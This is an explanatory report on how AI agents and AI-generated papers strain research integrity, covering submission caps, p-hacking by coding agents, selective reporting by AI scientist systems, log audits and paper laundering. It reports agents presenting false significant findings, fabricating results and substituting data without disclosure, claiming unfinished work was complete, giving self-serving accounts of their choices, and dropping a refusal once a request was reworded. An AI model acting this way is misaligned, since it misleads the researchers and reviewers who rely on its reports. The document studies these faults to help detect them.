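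Having more papers still helps a little, because a candidate with 1,000 can choose the luckiest five. Assessors should therefore ask how many papers the candidate chose from, and shouldn't rely on the papers' review scores. Committees started counting papers because this kind of assessment takes time.

### Caps, fees and bans

Venues that receive too many papers have mostly tried to limit the number of submissions. The largest experiment is at arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Since October, each person may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at a time. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has complained about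 both "thin papers of narrow scope" and several papers based on one study.

Under this cap, one submitter would need six months to submit the twelve thin papers from the earlier example, but could submit the two full papers together. This gives researchers an incentive to combine findings. However, the limit applies to each submitter, and telescoper (2026), who blogs about astrophysics and academic publishing, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

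Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap matches the time volunteer moderators have, not how much science people do, and that even rejected papers count towards it. This criticism is fair, because a flat limit applies equally to a productive laboratory and a paper mill, and the mill can probably find more names to submit under. Boboris describes the rule as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

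Conferences have the same problem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, ICLR has 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will limit each author to five papers in 2027. It will also publish every submission with its authors' names and require a video for each. An author could still get past the limit by recruiting co-authors, and could read a model-written script in the video, but fewer people will want to put their name and face to a paper they don't understand.

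The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, set a much looser limit of 25 papers per author, which will stop only the most extreme cases. The limit is stricter for newcomers, who may submit only one paper if none of its authors has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. They can easily get around this by adding an established researcher who did little of the work.

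Submission fees make it more expensive to submit many papers. According to its *Important Dates*, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI set a fee of $100 per submission in 2026, but waived it when none of a paper's authors appeared on any other submission. One author who submitted all twelve thin papers would pay $1,200, compared with $200 for the two full papers. At a 30% acceptance rate, the extra $1,000 would buy three more publications on average, which is cheap for a well-funded laboratory but expensive for a student. A paper mill could avoid the fee by selling each paper to a different author.

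In autumn 2025, arXiv began requiring review articles and opinion pieces in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, 404 Media reported. Authors can get around this by adding a small experiment and calling the result research. arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a submission contains unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a model's leftover comments, according to CERN Courier (2026). In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule will mainly catch careless people, because a program can check the references and delete the comments before submission.

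Some journals now discourage or reject papers based on open health datasets. Maupin and colleagues warn that this may only divert weak papers to other journals or datasets, and it also penalises people who use the data well. A milder approach is to require better reporting, as the *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* do, but a language model can easily fill in a reporting checklist. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, suggest ways for journals and reviewers to recognise formulaic manuscripts, but these will stop working once paper mills vary their titles and layouts.

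Suchak and colleagues would rather control access to the data. They want data providers to give each project an application number that its papers must cite, as UK Biobank, a large British health database, already does. This can't be enough by itself, because UK Biobank is one of the nine datasets in which Spick and colleagues found signs of mass production. Researchers could also explore the data under one application and write up the best result under another. Still, a public register of applications would let a reviewer see how many papers a group had drawn from the same data, which a reviewer can't tell from a single manuscript.

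## Searching the same data until a result is significant

Even a complete register of papers would leave out the analyses that never became papers. Within one study, a researcher decides which data to include, which variables to compare and which statistical model to fit. A specification is one complete set of these choices. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result. The search produces a single paper, so limits on submissions don't prevent it.

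Coding agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code, can do in minutes what used to take a researcher weeks. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers and found that 20% had adopted them.

### How the chance of a false positive grows

Suppose a job-training programme has no effect, and a researcher tests it separately in 20 groups of people. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. For k independent tests,

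chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred.

In a real study the tests usually overlap, because they use the same people and often nearly the same variables. Adding age to a model may hardly change the p-value, so the second test adds little chance of a false positive. If all 20 tests always agreed, the false-positive rate would stay at 5%.

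*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying such searches, measured the difference on artificial data with no real effect. A program tried up to 60 specifications, for which the formula gives a 95% chance of a significant result. In three common economic study designs, the program found one 33%, 48% and 67% of the time. In a fourth design it found one 97% of the time, slightly above the formula. There, the significant specifications all paired an adjusted estimate with a margin of error meant for the unadjusted one. That pairing makes a test invalid, and a search for low p-values will also turn up invalid tests. In all four designs, finding a typical false positive took about a second of computing or less.

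### One test, chosen after a look at the data

An agent can p-hack without running many tests. Suppose it charts the results for the 20 groups, notices that the programme seems to help women over 50, and runs a single test on them. If the groups are the same size and the agent picks the most striking one, the chance of a false positive is still 64%. The log shows only one test, even though the agent used the chart to compare all 20 groups.

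*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) shows with a small example that a mild preference for good-looking results also causes problems. An agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. It therefore picks the first analysis 95% of the time when p is 0.05 and 10% of the time when p is 0.9.

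If there is no real effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the agent picks the first analysis half the time. In 4.875% of all cases, it picks that analysis and the p-value is below 0.05. The false positive rate when it picks the first analysis is therefore 4.875% divided by one half, or 9.75%, almost twice the intended 5%. Running two independent tests and reporting the better one gives the same rate. The problem arises whenever the agent uses the same data to choose an analysis and to test it.

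### What agents report when there is nothing to find

To see how real agents behave, Gunsilius and colleagues created null data (data with no real effect) for an imaginary trial of an employment programme. Each of the 100 datasets had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half the participants randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, each measured after six and twelve months.

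According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was invited to explore the data and compare outcomes and groups, but it also had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. It had to use a set basic statistical method but could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the control variables.

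The last three columns of this table cover only the reports that led with a significant finding:

| Agent | Reports leading with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Agent applied its own correction | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 31% |
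| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 35% |

Every one of these significant findings was false. They came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but the individual analyses were mostly fine. When the researchers took analyses that GPT-6-Luna had chosen and ran them on fresh data with no effect, 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about what a sound test should give.

Agents might search for significant results in artificial data in ways they would not in real data, so the team also used data from three published economics studies. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of the studies and invented a treatment for the third. GPT-6-Luna presented a significant result as its main finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

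The prompt is rather leading, and an agent that presents its best result out of 300 as a lead for future work has done roughly what the team asked. The Claude models' reports were also fairly candid. Of the significant reports, 65% of Sonnet's and 54% of Opus's stated in the opening that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction or was consistent with chance, compared with 1% of GPT-6-Luna's. The harm these reports do therefore depends on who reads them. A careful person would discount many of Claude's findings, but a program that collects headline p-values would accept them all.

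### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The simplest correction for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Most of the agents did something like this without being asked, but Gunsilius and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it.

The correction works only if the researcher fixes the list of possible tests before seeing the data. The agents instead counted the tests they ran. An agent that finds a significant result early by chance may stop after six tests and multiply its p-value by six, although with other data it would have run a hundred. In an experiment on minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests on the full data, but between 6 and 194 when the team reran it on random subsets. In at least a quarter of those reruns, it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26.

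A correction can also be too harsh. Multiplying Sol's p-value of 0.027 by 26, the number of tests, raised it to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant, even though many of the tests overlapped. The team's own method, which estimates how much the result influenced the agent's choice, gave 0.053.

The agents also applied corrections inconsistently. On 49 datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but in 40 runs it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it made no correction. Two runs with equally good evidence could therefore reach different verdicts because only one included a correction.

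Even a good correction helps only if the reader sees it. The agents never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding, and they put it in the opening of only 7% to 25% of their reports of significant results.

### Two real questions

The minimum-wage experiment used the famous dataset from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data on 410 restaurants and asked them for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify.

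Nobody knows the true effect, so the team tested whether the agents' choices depended on the results. They reran each agent about 3,000 times on random samples of 150 restaurants. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the runs where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the first time, but only 7.2% of the others. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the figures were 18.1% and 8.9%. The measure of employment mattered a lot, and agents picked each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result than when it didn't.

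Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90% of the time, whatever the result. In 97% of the runs it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding, and in one of them it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet named Card and Krueger in 19% of the runs, so it may have remembered the published answer, but memory is probably not the main reason for its choices. When the team disguised the data, Sonnet named them in only 11% of the runs, and its choices still didn't depend on the results.

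The second question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. GPT-6-Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries, and a group that favours immigration asked it for "the most compelling finding" for a policy briefing. Luna ran the same analysis on six survey questions and got a negative estimate for each. It reported the result for unemployment support because that was "the clearest negative estimate". In its notes, Luna called this search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

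The reruns cast doubt on Luna's account of why it chose the unemployment analysis. Luna chose it in 79 of 500 runs where the result was at least as significant as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was less significant. Luna's finding went against the client's interest, so it was choosing a clear result rather than the answer the client wanted. An agent's own account of why it picked an analysis is weak evidence, even when the agent has been trying to restrain itself.

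### Opposite conclusions from a stated belief

An agent with a preferred answer can steer its search toward that answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested this on the same immigration question and on three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

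Each agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a short paragraph describing a belief. On immigration and coffee, half the paragraphs were in favour and half against. On the other two questions, half described belief in an effect and half described scepticism. All the agents had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each ran ten rounds of ten specifications, with the earlier results available, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents for each of the eight beliefs produced 160 reports.

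On all four questions, the two groups of agents reached different conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. The immigration data allow a comparison with people, because 42 research teams with known views on immigration had already analysed them. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one percentage point, and the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 2.8 points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and welfare attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

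The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents saw more results. For example, measuring immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while measuring it by new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more often. Agents also reacted differently to similar negative estimates. An anti-immigration agent noted a consistent pattern, while a pro-immigration agent changed the model because it suspected that other differences between countries had distorted the result. The suspicion was reasonable, but the agent might not have raised it about a positive estimate. At the end, agents on both sides chose results that suited their belief better than the average result from their last round.

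One agent's analysis, including all 100 specifications, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Someone who wanted support for a policy could commission ten such studies for less than $20 and publish only the most favorable one.

### Reviewers passed most of the reports

Few of these reports contained an obvious mistake. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field review each of 40 analyses, without telling them that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer was no stricter with one belief than with its opposite, and the researchers calculated the gaps between beliefs using only the reports it had passed.

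The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as a typical paper, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It usually didn't, and they had no way to see the other 99 specifications, which were the reason to distrust the result. The human reviewers also disagreed fairly often, so the 78% is approximate.

Better analysis does not solve this problem. In the minimum-wage experiment, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound, although Luna was clearly choosing among them based on their results. A reviewer who looks only for errors will pass more papers as agents become more competent, whether or not the agents select their results.

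### When agents resisted

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the persona experiment with the original prompts. Results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting significant effects that matched their belief. No agents running the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported such effects. The repeat used a corrected version of the data because the published file listed some survey respondents under the wrong country. The correction can't explain why the newer models differed, since Sonnet 4.6 behaved much the same on both versions.

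*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also found that agents could resist a stated belief. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the immigration question. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their choice of methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts.

An explicit instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis had a different effect. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Comparing only the estimates would not have revealed this change. Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule that turns estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. It had many estimates to choose from. Even under the neutral prompt, it produced about 53 per run, and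 roughly ten of them were negative and significant.

The wording of a request can also determine whether an agent searches at all. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, tested two agents on data from four published papers that had found little or no effect. According to *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when the researchers asked for an "upper-bound" estimate and told them to find it by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result. The agents then wrote programs that ran many specifications and ranked them by significance. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on how language models report statistics, adds that the results became more inflated where the study design left more choices open.

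Respectable-sounding prompts can also lead agents to fabricate results, which is worse than p-hacking. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked two agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the original paper. Some of the analyses could not be completed with the available data. The agents had recognised this under a normal prompt, but under the new one both made up plausible results and filled the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

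### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the difference comes from the models. The best evidence is the repeat of the persona experiment, which kept the prompts the same and found that the effect disappeared in newer models. But newer models aren't safe in general. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored its assigned belief and refused to pick the most significant minimum-wage result, yet it led with a false finding on 74% of the null datasets.

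The wording of the prompts may explain Sonnet's inconsistency. The minimum-wage prompt included an open request for the most "statistically compelling" result, which is close to a request for p-hacking. The null-data prompt was worded as a manager might word it, with a request for a compelling and defensible finding. This fits the pattern Asher and colleagues found, in which agents refused the obvious request but complied when it was disguised. The explanation is only a guess, because the two tasks also used different data and the GPT models complied with both prompts.

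The results also depend on the setup. Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 specifications and report one, so a small preference had many chances to affect the result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates that an agent produced, and that average will barely change if the agent merely singles out a convenient result. Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that a stated belief did not change the verdicts is therefore better evidence of resistance than the stable estimates are.

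The people using an agent can also select results. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn that researchers can keep rewriting a prompt until the model gives the answer they want. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately excluded this by keeping each prompt fixed, so their figures cover only selection by the agent. A person can also run an agent several times and keep the best result, and the log of that run will not show the others. If an agent finds a significant result in 54% of runs, three runs would produce at least one 90% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower.

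## Selective reporting by machine-learning research agents, and what their logs reveal

Machine-learning researchers can make a method look better than it is without calculating a p-value. They can pick easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training, report whichever measure of success looks best, or run many experiments and publish only the best result. Luo and colleagues looked for these four faults in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, which wrote the accepted workshop paper.

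### An invented task

A language model may have read about any public dataset during training, including which methods work on it, so a good result could come from memory. A system might also choose a famous dataset because it is widely used, which would look the same as choosing it because it is easy.

To avoid both problems, the researchers invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the correct label for a row is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might accept only rows that have exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI scientist has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled rows. The AI scientist gets training data, validation data for tuning the program, and the test data.

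Because the researchers had made the data themselves, they knew how hard each dataset was and what score an honest method could reach.

### Choosing benchmarks

The first experiment used 20 purpose-built datasets of increasing difficulty. The harder ones had longer rows, more kinds of symbol and more complicated rules. Each dataset had a meaningless five-letter name, and the list was shuffled before every run. The system had to choose four datasets after seeing only their names and a "best earlier score" for each, which was higher for the easier ones.

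Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs. Hiding the earlier scores made little difference (79.6%). The list was in random order, so this didn't favour easy datasets, but a user who happened to put the easy ones at the top would usually get an easy evaluation.

When The AI Scientist-v2 could see the earlier scores, 47.1% of the datasets it chose were at the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, it chose fairly evenly across the levels, and 18.0% were at the easiest. These figures cover only the roughly one-third of its research plans that named any datasets.

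The system made these choices before it ran any experiments, so it wasn't hiding bad results. A high earlier score also leaves less room for improvement, so an easy dataset is an odd choice for anyone who wants to beat the record. But the effect on readers is similar, because someone who sees high accuracy on four datasets can't tell that the system passed over harder ones.

### Test data and undisclosed substitutes

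The second experiment checked whether the systems trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with the labels only 80% of the time. A much higher score means the program has learned the wrong labels too, or the system didn't use the test set it was given.

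Each system did 20 runs, and neither trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% limit once, scoring 71% in a run that used only part of the dataset. That part may have contained fewer wrong labels by chance. In the run where it generated its own data, it scored 66%, below the limit, so the problem wasn't visible in the score and the researchers found it in the code.

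The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, and in four of them it scored between 97% and 100%. In all five it had used a sample of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes omitted this. A reviewer might well question a perfect score when the previous best was 80%, but a score of 71% against a previous best of 70% looks like ordinary progress.

Agents may make these substitutions to complete their task. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of honesty in AI scientists, cites earlier log analyses in which agents generated placeholder data after an experiment failed, then reported results as if it had worked.

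### Two equally good measures

Luo and colleagues invented two versions of accuracy to test whether the systems would report only the one with the higher score. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and there is no reason to prefer either. The researchers then flipped labels so that one measure fell more than the other. On one test set, a simple program scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure. On another, the shape measure gave the higher score. A system that reported only the higher score would use the colour measure for the first set and the shape measure for the second.

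Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which its instructions listed them. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape measure was less flattering. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the more flattering one, but three runs are too few to show a pattern.

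The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and used substitutes such as the F1 score or the training loss. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. Still, a paper that replaces the requested measure is hard to compare with earlier work, and its readers can't tell whether the choice was arbitrary or self-serving.

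### Reversing the test scores

The fourth experiment looked for post-hoc selection, which means running several versions and reporting the one that did best on the test data. In both systems, the internal reward comes from a language model that judges the experiments, and Luo and colleagues tested that judge directly:

1. They had the systems carry out 20 research projects and took five experiments from each. They chose the five so that the best one on the training data was also the best on the validation and test data, and so on down to the worst.
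2. They made a copy of each set of five and reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment now had the worst test score. They left the training and validation scores alone.
3. They showed the judge the original and reversed sets, ten times each, and recorded which experiment it picked.

A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments from both sets. The table shows how often each experiment won.

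| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both judges, but The AI Scientist-v2's judge much more than the other. That judge never picked the worst experiment from the original sets, but picked it about half the time once that experiment had the best test score.

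The reversed sets are unusual, which weakens the result a little. A careful researcher who saw an excellent validation score and a terrible test score would suspect a bug and might set that experiment aside. This could explain some of the move away from the top-ranked experiment, but it doesn't justify choosing the one with the worst training and validation scores.

Suppose five versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the system tests each on a different 1,000 examples. The scores will typically vary by a point or so, and the best of the five will average about 81.5%. A paper that reports only the best score would then show an improvement of about 1.5 points that doesn't exist. If the system tests all five on the same examples, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation is smaller.

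### Newer agents

The systems in these experiments ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Later studies have looked for similar faults in newer agents, though they haven't repeated the four experiments exactly.

The closest match to post-hoc selection comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection.

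Agents can be selective about reviews as well as results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They consulted several automated review tools, and R&D World reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents wrote a paper on each. GPT-6-Astra, one of the nine agents, then checked the papers, code and logs against rules the agents had seen in advance.

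Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 cases, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed in 68. The judge also flagged 23 papers for using held-out data during development, which Luo and colleagues had looked for but not found. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents failed every time.

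GPT-6-Astra was in effect marking its own work, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them and GPT-6-Astra had passed six, but both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the pass rate.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed the original verdicts, in which the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 52% of the checks for that fault, but selective reporting in only 5%. Selective reporting may have been more common than that, because a judge can't detect an unreported experiment that left no trace. The task required records such as a plan written before the evaluation, a log for each training run and a list of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

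Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of reported numbers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one case, the agent's paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three. Agents could avoid most of these errors by copying numbers into the paper automatically from labelled result files.

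### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from seeing a project's code and logs. They assembled 200 research projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from Google. It received a separate prompt for each fault, containing the original task, the paper and a list of things to check, such as whether the system had tuned its method on the test data. It had to answer yes or no and give its evidence. In one condition it saw only these materials, and in the other it also saw the code and logs.

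| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

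With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, leaked test data became the easiest fault to detect, because the code shows which data the program trains on. The auditor also caught 67% of post-hoc selection cases, up from 32%, because the logs list experiments that the paper leaves out. It might have caught more with a cleaner prompt, since the published version ends with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying mistake.

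These results probably overstate how well the auditor works. Leaked test data and misused measures were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, and the auditor was always told which fault to look for. It also received the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't show how much each contributed.

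False alarms are the main obstacle to using such an auditor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular fault. At the overall rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty. If a conference ran all four checks on a sound paper, and the checks' errors were independent, at least one check would flag it 77% of the time. Reviewers can use an audit like this to decide where to look, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether to reject a paper.

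Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Auditors can also check results by rerunning experiments, as the one in *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does after comparing a paper's claims with its code. A rerun can expose an invented number, but it won't reveal that the authors tried 40 versions and reported only the best.

Simply searching an agent's files for each number in its paper can be misleading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It certified 85 of 211 numbers, and human annotators agreed with 78 of those. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also genuine, so a failed check is a reason to look further but isn't evidence of misconduct.

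### What a log can hide

If an author runs the system ten times and keeps only the best run, even a complete log of that run won't show the other nine. Bills from the company that supplied the computing power would help reveal them, as would a log of the whole account kept by the model's provider. But authors could still hide runs by opening a second account.

Luo and colleagues edited logs to make their planted faults look genuine, and an author could just as easily edit a log to hide a real one. One defence is to deposit a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code calculated from the file, as soon as each run ends. Changing the file changes its hash, so a matching hash proves that nobody has edited the log since the deposit. It doesn't prove that the log was accurate or complete in the first place.

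The size of the records is also a problem. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a typical run by one agent, Kimi K3, had more than 4,000 recorded steps. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions because their result files were so large, and another 16 exceeded the storage limit. AI judges handle large records better. Lee and colleagues' judging took about 28 minutes per paper, while people in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) took an average of 2.2 hours per task to evaluate research on the inner workings of AI models.

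A venue that can't audit everything should start with the most impressive results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that a disproportionate share of the highest scores came from runs that broke the rules. Auditors also shouldn't exempt a paper because its log is too large, since that would encourage authors to submit enormous logs.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Logs can contain patient records, unreleased code or, in safety research, working methods for getting past a model's safeguards. They also contain user names and file paths, which could reveal the authors' identities in anonymous review. A conference could let only an AI auditor read the log and report its findings, but reviewers would then have to rely on its judgement without being able to check the evidence.

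Finally, an auditor shouldn't put much trust in the explanations agents write in their logs, such as GPT-6-Luna's claim that its search was only a "breadth check". Agents also misjudge their own progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analysed logs from agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the experiments the agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of them.

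An agent's automatic checks can be wrong for similar reasons. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check its progress against that schedule, and the program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. An auditor who compared the results with the original plan would have noticed the missing experiments.

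### Making logs a condition of publication

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper and to audit them. This would go well beyond ICLR's required section on AI use or the automated code audits at Agents4Science.

Many developers would have to release more than they do now for others to be able to repeat their systems' runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 AI scientist systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. According to the survey, a link to the code isn't enough unless it includes the data, scripts and software environment needed to rerun the work.

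A venue could ask for a standard table with one row per experiment, giving its purpose, settings and result, and whether it appears in the paper. A program could check the table against the raw log and reject incomplete submissions before review. Reviewers would then see on one page if a paper reports, for example, only one of 40 experiments. A general instruction to submit logs would probably achieve little alone, because the agents tested by Lee and colleagues had detailed instructions about which records to keep, and nearly all still failed to follow them fully.

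An honest author who lists 40 experiments may look worse than one who deleted 39 of them. If reviewers mark papers down just for having a long list, authors will learn to shorten their lists. Venues should penalize authors for leaving experiments out, and let those who disclose a long search show that their result holds up on new data.

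## Rewriting a paper to raise its review score

A paper's wording can sway its reviewers even when there is a complete record of the agent's experiments. Paper laundering is using a language model to rewrite a paper so that AI reviewers score it higher, without changing the science. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei, et al., 2026) puts the cost at about $0.25 a paper and notes that it can be done without breaking any conference's current rules.

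### Why a language model can reward style

An AI reviewer usually gets only the text of a paper, so it has to infer the quality of the experiments from the description. Good research and polished prose tend to go together in the published writing that language models learn from. A model may therefore treat polished prose as evidence of good research, even when another model wrote it.

Human reviewers also work mostly from the text, but an author can't ask one to score 20 drafts overnight. The model that writes a paper may also share the reviewing model's preferences, because developers train both on similar text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. The AI-written papers might have been better, so experiments that rewrite the same paper are stronger evidence.

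### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues had an AI reviewer assess 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026. They then gave a second model each paper's source file and review, and told it to fix every weakness and aim for the top score while keeping the figures, the tables and roughly the same length. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT models did the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits the idea that models from the same family share preferences.

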